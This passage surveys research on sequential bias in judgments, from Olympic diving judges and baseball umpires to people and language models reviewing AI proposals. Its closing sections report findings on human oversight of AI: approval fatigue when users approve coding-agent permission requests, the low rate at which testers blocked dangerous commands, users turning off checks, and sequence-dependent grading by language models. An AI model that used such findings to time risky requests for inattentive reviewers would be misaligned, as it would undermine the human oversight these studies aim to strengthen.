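Sports scores can easily mislead because of the order of performances. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) covers 3,872 scores from the finals of eight events at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. In each final, eight pairs of divers competed over five or six rounds, and 11 judges scored every dive. Across each whole competition, judges' scores had positive correlations of 0.04 to 0.29 with the scores they had given just before, which looks like assimilation or anchoring.

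The more likely cause of the positive correlation is that dives become harder in later rounds and scores fall, which would produce it even if one dive had no effect on how judges scored the next. When Kramer analysed each round separately, the correlation was between −0.19 and −0.36 in six events and about zero in the other two. He concluded that judges show contrast effects.

That conclusion is doubtful because each correlation within a round comes from only eight dives. In such a short series, even independent scores would produce an average correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, for the same reason that short lists of yes-or-no decisions appear to alternate. Kramer's eight estimates average −0.21, which is not much lower.

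A computer draws the order at random only once per event, so a strong pair that dives after a weak one does so in every round and in front of every judge. Even perfectly accurate scores could then show a strong negative correlation. Kramer's confidence intervals treat the judges and rounds as separate evidence, but the data contain only eight random orders. The analysis controls for the difficulty of the dive but not for the divers' ability, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

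Other scoring studies differ on the direction of the effect. Kramer cites one that found gymnasts' scores at the 2004 Olympics moved toward the previous gymnast's score, and another that found no such effect at the 2009 world championships. He also cites research in which student essay scores moved toward the previous essay's score, though perhaps less after a longer interval. Marking essays is more like reviewing written proposals than judging diving is, but neighbouring scores would also be similar if a rater gradually became stricter or more lenient.

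### Emergency patients and shared rooms

In a hospital, there may be good reason for one decision to affect the next. In *Unveiling Bias in Sequential Decision Making*, David, Cochran and Zayas-Cabán (2023) studied 27,831 visits to the emergency department of a large academic hospital, where a physician at the entrance sends each patient either to a traditional room or to an area for less serious cases. They asked how that choice affects the care of later patients.

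Most methods for estimating cause and effect assume that one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome. Statisticians call it interference when it does. In an emergency department, the twentieth patient's care could depend on all 19 earlier choices. If each choice has two options, there are 524,288 possible histories, far too many to compare.

David and colleagues adapt methods for a single patient who receives a series of treatments. In their version, the stream of patients takes the place of the single patient, and each routing choice takes the place of a treatment. They compare what follows each of the two possible choices, given the same earlier history. This requires one comparison for each step back in time, instead of one for every possible history.

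Their method allows a choice to affect later patients in the same series, such as one day's arrivals, but not patients in another series. It also allows the number of patients to be unpredictable and to depend on earlier choices. The estimates use two statistical models, usually one for the choices and one for the outcomes. They are "doubly robust", which means they can still be correct if one of the models is wrong.

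David and colleagues found that sending a patient to the area for less serious cases significantly affected the care of later patients. Doing so may leave a room free, which the physician can sensibly give to the next patient, so the effect need not be a mistake in judgment. Patients also don't arrive in random order, so the result depends on the records containing everything that influenced both where a patient was sent and how later patients were treated. A sudden rush of patients, for example, could affect both.

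Radbruch and Schiprowski mention two other medical studies. In one, physicians changed how they delivered babies after complications in the previous delivery, so they reacted to an outcome and not just to their own decision. In the other, physicians tended to repeat their previous decision.

### What the direction seems to depend on

The studies differ in how they ordered the cases and in what they measured about the previous one:

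| Study | Order of cases | What was measured earlier | Next judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonsohn and Gino | Scheduled, not randomised | Interviewer's average score that day | Lower after high scores |
| Radbruch and Schiprowski | Close to random | Previous candidate's quality, and the vote | Lower after a good candidate or a yes |
| Hartzmark and Shue | Dates set weeks ahead | Quality of other companies' news | Less favourable after good news |
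| Kramer | Random once, then fixed | Judge's previous score | Higher overall but lower within most rounds |
| David and colleagues | Order of arrival | Physician's previous routing choice | Later care changed |

The clearest pattern is that a better case made the next judgment less favourable. This held for interviews and earnings news when researchers measured the quality of the previous case separately from the reviewer's own answer, and when the order of cases had little to do with merit.

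The influence of the previous answer is less clear. In the laboratory, people's ratings moved toward their last rating and away from the last item. The interviewers, daters, judges and physicians had made the earlier judgments themselves, so they could react to both the last case and their own answer to it. In the interviews, the combined effect was negative. No study assigned the earlier votes at random, so people may still be drawn toward their last answer even if a stronger contrast effect outweighs this.

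Similarity between cases affects the size of the effect but does not reliably predict its direction. The interviewers showed stronger contrast when candidates were similar. In the gymnastics experiments that Kramer describes, scores moved toward the previous one when people thought of the gymnasts as similar, and away from it when they thought of them as different. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), people rated the beauty of very different images, and the order of the images did not affect how much repeated ratings varied.

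The reviewer's task may matter more. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that interviewers are trying to tell candidates apart, which makes assimilation unlikely. An essay rater trying to apply the same scale to every script may instead use the last score as a guide to the next. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same cases in the same order and asking some to pick out the best and others to apply a fixed standard.

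## Baseball umpires, whose calls can be checked

In baseball, if the batter does not swing at the pitcher's throw, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike or a ball. The umpire should call a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, a space above the plate between the batter's knees and roughly the middle of the chest, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

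A typical fastball reaches the plate in about 450 milliseconds and is above it for only about 10 milliseconds (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024, *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*). Cameras have tracked the pitches in every major-league stadium since 2008. The system takes 27 images of the ball in flight and fits a curve to them (Deshpande and Wyner, 2017, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing*).

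Of the large sets of real decisions discussed here, only the umpires' calls let researchers identify each mistake, by comparing the call with the path of the ball. Asylum records don't show which decisions were right, and the interview studies could only compare one assessor's opinion with those of others. The loan-officer experiment had correct answers, but its decisions affected no real loans.

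Essay raters who apply a fixed standard may use their last score as a guide to the next, which would make their scores too similar. Umpires also have to apply a fixed standard, but their consecutive calls differ too often. A fixed standard therefore does not by itself make people repeat their last answer.

### The size of the effect

Chen and colleagues used data on about 3.5 million pitches from the 2008 to 2012 seasons. Their main sample contains about 1.5 million called pitches that followed another called pitch in the same inning, made by 127 umpires in 12,564 games. The umpires called 31% of these pitches strikes and were right 87% of the time.

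Two pitches that look alike can differ in many ways that affect the call. After a playoff game in 2015, New York Yankees fans complained that the umpire had called strikes on pitches by the Houston Astros and balls on similar pitches by their own team. Deshpande and Wyner examine one such pair. Both pitches missed the strike zone, but the Astros' pitch missed by less. The pitchers, catchers, batters and numbers of balls and strikes also differed.

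Chen and colleagues therefore control for whether the pitch was in the strike zone, which three-inch square it passed through, its speed, spin and curve, and the state of the game. Because the regression includes the correct answer, any remaining effect of the previous call reflects mistakes. The table shows the change in the chance of a strike call, in percentage points. The second column compares a previous strike call with a previous ball call, and the last three compare each pair of earlier calls with two ball calls.

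| Pitches included | After a strike | After strike-strike | After ball-strike | After strike-ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All called pitches | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Consecutive called pitches | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Consecutive, current pitch borderline | −3.5 | −4.8 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| Consecutive, current pitch obvious | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The 1.5-point figure in Chen and colleagues' introduction applies only to consecutive called pitches, with no swing in between. For all called pitches, the effect was 0.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 1.0).

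Umpires were less likely to call a strike when the last two calls were a ball and then a strike than when they were a strike and then a ball. The urn model of the gambler's fallacy predicts this effect of order, but a simple quota does not. The same comparison narrowly missed statistical significance in the asylum data, but it was highly significant here.

The average effect is small in practice. By the formula given earlier, an effect of 0.9 points reverses about 0.4% of calls, or roughly one call every two games. Some of those reversals correct mistakes, so the net result is about one extra mistake every three games. Umpires made about 16 mistakes per game in the same sample.

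The two statistical errors that can distort such estimates hardly matter here. Umpires differ little in how often they call strikes, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so pooling them creates a spurious positive effect of only about 0.05 points. Each umpire made about 12,000 of the calls in the data on average, so subtracting an umpire's own average would barely lower the estimate.

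### Borderline and obvious pitches

Chen and colleagues classed a pitch as borderline if it passed within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, and as obvious if it was within three inches of the centre or at least six inches outside the edge. Umpires correctly called about 60% of the borderline pitches and 99% of the obvious ones.

The previous call had about fifteen times as much effect on a borderline pitch as on an obvious one, and two strike calls in a row had about nine times as much. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because a pitch that is hard to call should lead to more mistakes in both directions, but not to mistakes that depend on the last call. The pattern fits the urn model, in which earlier decisions change only borderline cases.

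Reversing a borderline call usually reduces accuracy only slightly, because the original call was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Even if umpires called half of the borderline pitches strikes, an effect of 3.5 percentage points would reverse about 1.7% of those calls but raise the error rate by only about 0.4 points. The bias may do more harm to consistency, since identical pitches can get different calls.

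It is surprising that umpires lean away from their last call, because people in laboratory experiments on perception usually lean toward their last answer. An umpire's task is more like those experiments than like an asylum hearing, since the umpire judges the position of an object after a brief look. Hasty visual judgment is therefore not enough to produce a bias toward the previous answer. Umpires have far more practice than laboratory volunteers, and they may have firmer ideas about what a normal sequence of pitches looks like, but nobody has tested whether either explains the difference.

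### Pitchers also react to the last call

A pitcher can take the last call into account when choosing where to throw, so the order of pitches is not random. If pitchers tended to miss the zone after getting a strike, even a perfect umpire's calls would tend to alternate.

To check this, Chen and colleagues reran the regression with the pitch's true location in place of the umpire's call. Among consecutive called pitches, the pitch after a strike call was slightly more likely to be in the zone and was closer to the centre on average. The pitchers' behaviour therefore creates positive dependence, which would hide the umpires' negative dependence rather than produce it.

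The control for location is fairly rough, because each square is three inches wide, as wide as the whole band of borderline pitches. Two pitches in the same square can therefore differ in how much they look like strikes. Any remaining difference should make the effect look smaller, because pitches after a strike call tend to be closer to the centre. Once the regression included the squares, the previous call no longer predicted the location of the next pitch.

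The tracking system's record of the strike zone is also imperfect. The top and bottom of the zone depend on the batter, and Deshpande and Wyner describe the recorded limits as approximate. If the system sets the top too low for a tall batter, an umpire who correctly calls several high strikes will seem to make the same mistake each time. This too would make calls look positively dependent.

Catchers can also influence calls by "framing" a pitch, or catching it in a way that makes it look more like a strike. Framing could raise the number of strike calls throughout a game, but Chen and colleagues point out that catchers have no reason to do it more after a ball than after a strike.

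### Make-up calls

An umpire who suspects that the last call was unfair may favour the other side on the next pitch, which baseball fans call a make-up call. Make-up calls would produce negative dependence even if the umpire had no mistaken belief about sequences.

If make-up calls were the main cause, the effect should be largest after mistakes. Chen and colleagues found the reverse among consecutive called pitches:

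- After a correct call, the effect was −1.8 points, compared with −0.7 after an incorrect one.
- After an obvious pitch, it was −1.8 points, compared with −1.2 after a borderline one.
- After a borderline pitch that the umpire got right, it was −1.4 points, compared with −0.8 after one the umpire got wrong.

An umpire has little reason to feel guilty about calling a strike on a pitch down the middle, so make-up calls cannot explain the effect after obvious pitches. They could still explain some other calls. A mistaken strike call may mean that the umpire is generous with strikes that day, or that the catcher is good at framing pitches. Either would make another strike call more likely, which could hide a tendency to make up for the mistake.

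Chen and colleagues also looked at what happened when the teams switched between batting and fielding. An umpire who wanted to treat both teams equally would follow a strike against one team's batter with a strike against the other's, but the researchers found no sign of this.

There is modest evidence that umpires might alternate their calls because they worry about how a streak looks to the crowd. The tendency to alternate was about 19% stronger in the fifth of games with the highest attendance than in games with average attendance, but this difference was only marginally significant. The tendency also grew by a little under 10% for each standard deviation increase in how much the situation mattered to the game's result. Fans and commentators watch every major-league game closely, so these comparisons cannot show what umpires would do with no audience.

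### A reaction to the pitch or to the call

Comparing borderline with obvious pitches also helps to separate umpires' reactions to the last pitch from their reactions to the last call. Obvious strikes passed near the centre of the zone and obvious balls well outside it, while borderline strikes and balls were all within an inch and a half of the edge. After a borderline pitch, the previous call still had two-thirds of the effect it had after an obvious one. It should have had almost no effect if umpires were only contrasting each pitch with the location of the last.

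Mistaken borderline calls provide a sharper test because the called strikes were actually outside the zone and the called balls were inside it. If umpires were contrasting each pitch with the true location of the previous one, they would be more likely to call a strike after a strike call. They were still less likely to do so, by an estimated 0.8 points. Umpires seem to have been reacting to their own previous call or to where they believed that pitch had gone. Tracking data can't distinguish between these explanations because they record the ball's location, not the umpire's impression of it.

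The larger effect after obvious pitches may be partly due to contrast with the previous pitch. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would also fit a gambler's fallacy that grows stronger when the umpire is more certain of the last outcome.

### The count as useful information

The count is the number of balls and strikes on the current batter, in that order, so 3-0 means three balls and no strikes. In *Umpires aren't compassionate; they're Bayesian*, Molyneux (2016) notes that the strike zone that umpires call is only about two-thirds as large at 0-2 as at 3-0. A strike call changes the count, so an umpire who responded only to the count could appear to be responding to the last call.

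One explanation is that umpires may hesitate to call a third strike or a fourth ball because they do not want to decide the outcome of a batter's turn. Molyneux, writing for Baseball Prospectus, argues instead that umpires use the count to make better guesses. With two strikes, pitchers usually throw outside the strike zone and batters swing at anything close, so a pitch the batter lets go was probably a ball.

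Gelman (2016) restates this argument in terms of Bayes' rule, in which the umpire multiplies the evidence from the pitch by how common strikes are at that count. Suppose an umpire gets a view of a close pitch that is twice as likely if the pitch was a strike as if it was a ball. The shares of strikes below are invented for illustration:

- At 3-0, half of the close pitches that batters let go are strikes. The odds are 1 to 1 before the umpire sees the pitch and 2 to 1 afterwards, so the pitch is a strike with probability 67%.
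- At 0-2, one in five is a strike. The odds are 1 to 4 beforehand and 1 to 2 afterwards, so the probability is 33%.

To be right as often as possible, an umpire who sees two pitches that look the same should call a strike if the count is 3-0 and a ball if it is 0-2. The rules don't allow this, because only the pitch's location should matter. Using the count can therefore make umpires more accurate overall but unfair on some pitches.

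Chen and colleagues deal with this problem by giving each of the twelve possible counts its own term in the regression. For example, a batter can reach 1-1 by taking a ball and then a strike, or a strike and then a ball. The count is the same either way, so it cannot explain a difference in how umpires call the next pitch. In the consecutive sample, a strike call was about 1.2 percentage points less likely after a ball and then a strike than after a strike and then a ball. For borderline pitches, the difference was about 3.2 points.

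Pitches that follow a strike call are slightly more likely to be in the zone, so an umpire who used all the available information would, if anything, lean slightly toward calling another strike. The remaining effect goes in the opposite direction, so it looks like a mistake.

One weakness is that umpires call only the pitches that batters don't swing at. If a batter who has just taken a strike becomes more likely to swing at pitches that look like strikes, the pitches left for the umpire may look less like strikes than their location suggests. Controlling for count, speed and curve should remove much of this bias, but these controls cannot capture everything the batter sees.

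### An earlier and much larger estimate

In *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Green and Daniels (2014) reported a much larger effect of the last call. They analysed just over a million calls by 75 umpires from 2009 to 2011. For each umpire, they estimated the chance of a strike call at each pitch location in a neutral situation, with fewer than three balls, fewer than two strikes and no call on the previous pitch. They then measured how that chance changed in other situations.

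For a pitch that an umpire would normally call a strike half the time, a strike call on the previous pitch lowered the chance of another strike call by 17 percentage points, while a ball call made almost no difference. Two strikes against the batter lowered the chance by 19 points, and three balls raised it by 8.

The count probably accounts for some of the 17 points. Green and Daniels controlled for two-strike and three-ball counts but not for the difference between no strikes and one. In a neutral count, a batter whose last pitch was a called strike always has one strike, while the comparison group includes the first pitch to each batter, when there are none. The count is unlikely to explain all 17 points, because Chen and colleagues found broadly similar effects when they left it out of their regression.

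The studies also define a close pitch differently. Green and Daniels estimate the effect exactly where each umpire is most uncertain, while Chen and colleagues average over a band around the official edge. These may be different places, since Flannagan and colleagues estimate that umpires called a zone about 2 feet wide in 2008, compared with 1.42 feet in the rules. It is unclear whether this difference could explain the rest of the gap between 3.5 and 17 points. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on because it controls better for the count.

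Green and Daniels describe the adjustments for the count as biases. By their estimate, the average umpire must be 64% sure of a strike to call a third strike half the time. But they base this percentage on how often the same umpire calls strikes at that location in neutral situations. It leaves out how often such pitches are strikes when the batter already has two strikes, which Molyneux thinks umpires take into account. Green has since used the term "statistical discrimination" when discussing the research with Knowledge at Wharton, and Gelman uses the same term for this use of averages.

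Green and Daniels also compared calls with and without time pressure. In about 2% of calls, the umpire must decide at once because the catcher needs to know whether to throw to another base. Umpires were even more reluctant to call a third strike in these cases, which Green and Daniels take as a sign that the reluctance comes from intuition rather than deliberation. An umpire with less time to examine the pitch might also sensibly rely more on what usually happens. When the batter had three balls, a strike call on the previous pitch had no visible effect, with or without time pressure.

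### Accuracy has improved more than bias

Umpires have become much more accurate since those seasons. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, they got a record 92.83% of calls right in 2025. This is partly because the league, when grading umpires, reduced the margin it allowed around the edge of the zone, and umpires responded by calling more balls. They made fewer mistakes on pitches outside the zone, but their accuracy on pitches inside it fell by 1.7 percentage points.

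Umpires still find close pitches difficult, and in 2025 they correctly called 82.2% of those within one ball's width of the edge of the strike zone. The previous call mainly affects such pitches, so it could still bias some decisions.

More accurate umpires seem less affected by the previous call. Chen and colleagues measured each umpire's accuracy in other games and found that the effect was about a quarter smaller for an umpire one standard deviation more accurate than average. This suggests that the effect has shrunk as umpires have improved, but comparing different umpires does not show whether training would reduce the effect in the same umpire.

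Flannagan and colleagues studied how umpires' calls changed from 2008 to 2015, using about three million calls by 121 umpires. During this period, the league monitored and trained umpires and gave them incentives to be accurate. For each season, the researchers estimated the size and shape of the strike zone that umpires called, and how sharply their calls switched from strikes to balls at its edge. The called zone moved closer to the official one, and umpires applied its edge more consistently.

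Umpires called a larger strike zone when the home team was pitching, and this bias toward the home team stayed roughly constant as their accuracy improved. The influence of the count of balls and strikes on the width of the zone fell moderately, but its influence on the height hardly changed.

A person can therefore get better at seeing each case and still tend to favour one side. Flannagan and colleagues conclude that reducing a bias requires training aimed at that bias. They didn't measure the effect of the previous call, which may respond differently to training. A mistaken expectation matters less when the umpire sees the pitch more clearly, but pressure from a home crowd might still affect every close call.

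### Automated calls in Korea

In 2024, the Korea Baseball Organization, South Korea's top league, began using an automated system to call all balls and strikes. The system tracks each pitch and sends the call to the umpire's earpiece. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, compared the last seasons in which umpires made these calls with the first automated seasons.

Cho and Lee focused on pitches within 5.5 centimetres of the edge of the zone and held location fixed. At 2-0, 3-0 and 3-1, human umpires called strikes 6.1 percentage points more often than at other counts with fewer than two strikes. With two strikes, they called them 6.7 points less often. Under the automated system, the differences were only 0.7 and 0.2 points, and neither was detectable. Cho and Lee note that this replicates Lee and Ko's (2026) finding that the influence of the count disappeared.

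A machine that uses only the ball's location cannot respond to the count, so this result is mainly useful as a check on the method. Suppose pitches at 0-2 tended to be slightly farther from the zone than others in the same location category. The regression would then find fewer strike calls at 0-2 even if umpires ignored the count. It would still find fewer after a machine took over, because the machine would also call those pitches balls more often. The difference almost vanished once a machine made the calls, so it must have come mainly from the umpires.

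The same check would also work for the previous-call effect. If machine calls showed the same negative dependence after controls for location, the dependence would come from flawed controls. If they showed none, the effect in umpires would be more credible. Cho and Lee did not run this test.

Under human umpires, some catchers also consistently got more strike calls than their teammates. Estimates of this advantage from alternating games in the same season correlated at 0.60 to 0.81. Once the machine made the calls, these differences could no longer be distinguished from noise. Korean umpires had shown no detectable bias toward the home team even before the change, so the persistent home bias in the American data is not an inevitable part of umpiring.

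### Umpires whose calls can be overturned

Umpires in the main US league still make every call, but since 2026 the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge it immediately. An automated system then displays the pitch's location and determines the final call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire's call stands.

In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) report that players challenged 8,447 calls between the start of the season and 24 August. The system overturned 53.6% of them. That rate is far above the umpires' overall error rate because players chose which calls to challenge and used only about 5% of their opportunities.

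Lee and colleagues asked whether an overturned call changed the umpire's later calls. They estimated the point at each edge of the strike zone where the umpire switched from calling strikes to calling balls. They then compared how that point moved after an overturned call with how it moved after a challenge the umpire won.

After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's boundary moved outward for the rest of the game (p = 0.014), so the umpire became more willing to call strikes. The boundary moved mainly at the edge where the mistake was. After the system changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inward, but this could have been chance (p = 0.145). Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

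Part of the shift might arise even if umpires did not respond to the ruling. Players can get a ball overturned only when the umpire has missed a strike, so if the calls before the ruling include the challenged one, they include a strike wrongly called a ball. Suppose an umpire calls strikes on half of the close pitches at one edge, and makes four such calls before the ruling and four after it. If the fourth call is the overturned ball, the expected share of called strikes is 37.5% before the ruling and 50% after it, although the umpire's standard has not changed.

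Lee and colleagues had only about eight calls for each edge in each game, so one selected mistake could noticeably change the result. Comparing overturned calls with upheld ones doesn't solve this, because an upheld ball was not a mistake. An apparent shift produced this way would also be limited to one edge and disappear by the next game. The results therefore suggest that umpires respond to correction, but they are weak evidence of how strongly.

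Even if umpires do respond to overturned calls, that response would differ from the previous-decision effect. When the system announces that a called ball should have been a strike, the umpire has good reason to become more willing to call strikes. In the data from 2008 to 2012, umpires received no such rulings during the game, and the previous-decision effect was strongest after correct calls.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Cho and Lee estimated the effect of the previous call, so the figures of 0.9 and 1.5 points still come from calls made between 2008 and 2012. Umpires have since become more accurate, and challenges have been introduced, so the figures may be too high for umpires today.

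The count still influenced umpires under the new challenge system. They called a smaller strike zone in 2026 than earlier trends predicted, but it remained largest at 3-0 and smallest at 0-2. If Molyneux is right that umpires make fewer mistakes by using the count, challenges give them little reason to stop using it. The previous-call effect has no such benefit, so challenges might affect it differently.

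## Studies of people and models reviewing AI output in sequence

No published study appears to have estimated the previous-decision effect for people who approve or reject an AI system's proposals. Researchers have instead varied when an AI makes its mistakes, where a file appears in a code review, and how many requests a user has already answered. The closest estimate of the effect comes from language models that graded research proposals.

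### When the AI's mistakes come early or late

Several experiments show people a series of AI answers and vary when the wrong ones appear, so they control whether each answer is correct rather than what the reviewer decides about it. Someone who has just caught an AI in an error has reason to be more careful with its next answer. If reviewers of AI proposals respond this way, one rejection should make another more likely. This positive dependence could hide negative dependence caused by contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

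Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, analysed responses from 111 people who reviewed 40 labels that a simulated AI had given to photographs of insects and similar animals. Nineteen of the labels were correct. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others all the wrong ones. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five labels. Among people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, average trust was significantly lower when the wrong labels came first. The order made no detectable difference to novices, who trusted the system either way, probably because they could not spot its mistakes.

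The difference in average trust is weak evidence of bias. Participants who simply reported the share of labels that had been correct so far would have averaged 80% across the eight reports with the correct labels first and 17% with the wrong ones first. Better evidence comes from the end of the session, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. The trained participants still gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy if its mistakes had come first. Only 8 of the 27 in that group said their trust had risen, although every label after the 21st was correct.

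In *Anchoring Bias and XAI*, Nourani and colleagues (2021) had 110 students, with the help of an AI system that searched cooking videos, check whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules. Students who began with rules the system handled well made more errors than those who began with rules it handled badly, probably because they came to rely on it too much. The order of the rules accounted for about 6% of the variation in error rates.

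Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, used a task closer to approving proposals. In their first experiment, 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. The AI was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed constant for a third.

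The three groups placed their boxes almost equally well. Order had its clearest effect on difficult photographs where the AI's box was wrong. People's final boxes overlapped the AI's wrong boxes by 19% on average when most of the AI's mistakes came early, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing mistakes early seems to have made people slightly less willing to accept a doubtful box.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the AI had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, but average agreement with it in the second was almost the same in all three groups (63%, 62% and 61%).

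Participants in these experiments made a yes-or-no choice about every box, but an effect of the previous decision would be hard to detect in the data. Everyone in a group saw the photographs in the same order, so each photograph always followed the same previous photograph. Whether someone had confirmed the previous box would depend largely on their skill and trust, which would also affect their next choice.

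Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether early or late mistakes do more to reduce people's trust in AI or reliance on it. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. An early error significantly reduced how much people relied on the advice, but a late one did not. Trust fell after both and recovered quickly. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* also describes research in which early errors reduced trust in an AI more than late ones did.

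In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found that trust fell most when a serious error came last. Each of the 364 participants viewed 14 images in the role of a military operator or a social media moderator. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one. Average trust was 2.72 out of 5 when a serious false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. The drop was clear only in the military version.

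The two findings may be compatible. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, after the last image, so people who saw an early mistake could have regained their trust over the 13 correct answers. The study did not measure whether people accepted the AI's next answer after the mistake.

### Trust that carries over to the next recommendation

Research also suggests that an AI's past answers affect how much reviewers trust it later. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confidently wrong answers can lower a user's trust over many later interactions. Statistical models predict trust better when they include past interactions. These results concern the AI's past answers, not the user's own past decisions.

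*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that the more a person trusts the AI after one problem, the more likely they are to accept its recommendation on the next. This resembles the regression for judges and umpires, with trust in place of the previous decision. But some people always trust the AI more than others, and pooling them could create a false appearance of positive dependence, as pooling lenient and strict judges can. Trust is also a poor substitute for the previous decision, because someone can reject a recommendation and still trust the AI.

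Studies of anchoring on AI advice address a different question, whether the AI's answer to a case pulls the person's answer to the same case toward it. Even that is hard to establish. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, a critique of one such study, Collins points out that the researchers could observe only whether people disagreed with the AI. People who agreed might have started from its answer and adjusted too little, or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

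### File order in code review

Programmers often review each other's changes to a project before adding them, and AI agents now propose such changes too. A proposed set of changes, called a pull request, may contain many files, and the most popular review tools list them alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files near the top of the list received more comments, even when the analysis controlled for factors such as the number of lines added.

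Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they switched the positions of two files with defects. For one type of defect, the odds that a reviewer found it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If reviewers found that defect half the time when its file came first, they would find it about 26% of the time when it came last. Position made no difference for the other type of defect.

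*Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that the study had 106 participants, who spent significantly less time on later files. It describes defects in the first file as 64% more likely to be found than those in the last, but this is not the same as the odds being 64% lower in the last file. In the example above, 64% lower odds would make defects in the first file 89% more likely to be found.

The experiment isolates the effect of a file's position in the review order. A reviewer who pays less attention to later files will miss more defects in them, whatever they decided about the previous file. The result still applies to a large proposal from a coding agent, because the reviewer may examine some parts much less carefully than others.

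### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents can ask for permission many times in a session, so their logs contain long series of approvals. Anthropic reported the most recent approval rate, 97%, in August 2026, but did not report whether approving one request changed the chance of approving the next. No one appears to have tested a published log for this effect.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers could not provide one either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command and so made only one informative decision. If the testers behaved like ordinary users, nearly all had approved the request just before that command, which leaves too few rejections for comparison.

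The experiment does show how much attention can lapse, since testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and an automated classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention when they keep clicking "approve". The testers' block rate changed with the length of the session and the classifier's did not, but that doesn't show whether one of the classifier's verdicts affected the next.

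Even a complete log would be hard to interpret, because users and software both affect which requests appear in it. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. These choices keep much of the routine work out of the log, so requests that were originally far apart appear next to each other. In the automatic mode, the software starts asking the user again after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The requests users see at that point are probably riskier than usual.

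### Language models that grade many proposals together

Language models can also act as reviewers, and researchers can give them the same cases hundreds of times in different orders. Li and Ding did this in the experiment with 30 research proposals described earlier, in which an acceptance made another less likely for all three models. Their equation predicts the log-odds of an acceptance, which is the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no:

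log-odds of a yes = θ + β₁ × Y(t − 1) + β₂ × Y(t − 2) + β₃ × Y(t − 3) + γ × F + u

Here θ is the model's judgment of the current proposal's quality, and each Y is 1 if the model accepted the corresponding earlier proposal and 0 if not. F is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 otherwise, and u is the model's leniency in that batch.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the last decision affected the next one (β₁ = −0.529). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the last three decisions did, with coefficients of −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. For GPT-5.4-mini, the last decision and the one three places back had an effect. The table uses the Gemini and Claude coefficients to show each model's chance of accepting a proposal after different pairs of decisions, assuming the chance would be 50% after a run of rejections. Each pair lists the more recent decision second.

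| Last two decisions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No-no | 50% | 50% |
| Yes-no | 50% | 41% |
| No-yes | 37% | 26% |
| Yes-yes | 37% | 19% |

These effects on borderline proposals are much larger than the 3.5-point effect that Chen and colleagues found for umpires' calls on borderline pitches. Gemini's 13-point drop is also about twice the raw difference of 6.4 points in acceptance rates. The raw difference is smaller partly because it includes proposals that the model almost always accepts or almost always rejects, and partly because it pools lenient batches with strict ones.

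Li and Ding checked their equation on 100 new batches. It predicted how often each model would give the same or a different answer to proposals one to three places apart, and 34 of the 36 observed frequencies fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The equation describes these models' behaviour well but doesn't explain why they behave this way.

Claude Haiku's pattern fits three explanations: the gambler's fallacy with an urn that refills, contrast with the last two cases, and a bar that rises after each yes. It doesn't fit a simple quota. Gemini's pattern fits contrast with only the last case. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Hagendorff and colleagues that GPT models show the gambler's fallacy when they predict sequences. The fallacy is therefore a plausible cause here, but Li and Ding did not ask the models before each proposal what they expected.

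The equation also leaves out the quality of the previous proposal, so β₁ may partly measure contrast with that proposal. Each batch put all 30 proposals in one context (the text a model can read when it answers), so the model may have compared a proposal with others it had not yet graded. This isn't possible in a review queue where later proposals haven't arrived yet.

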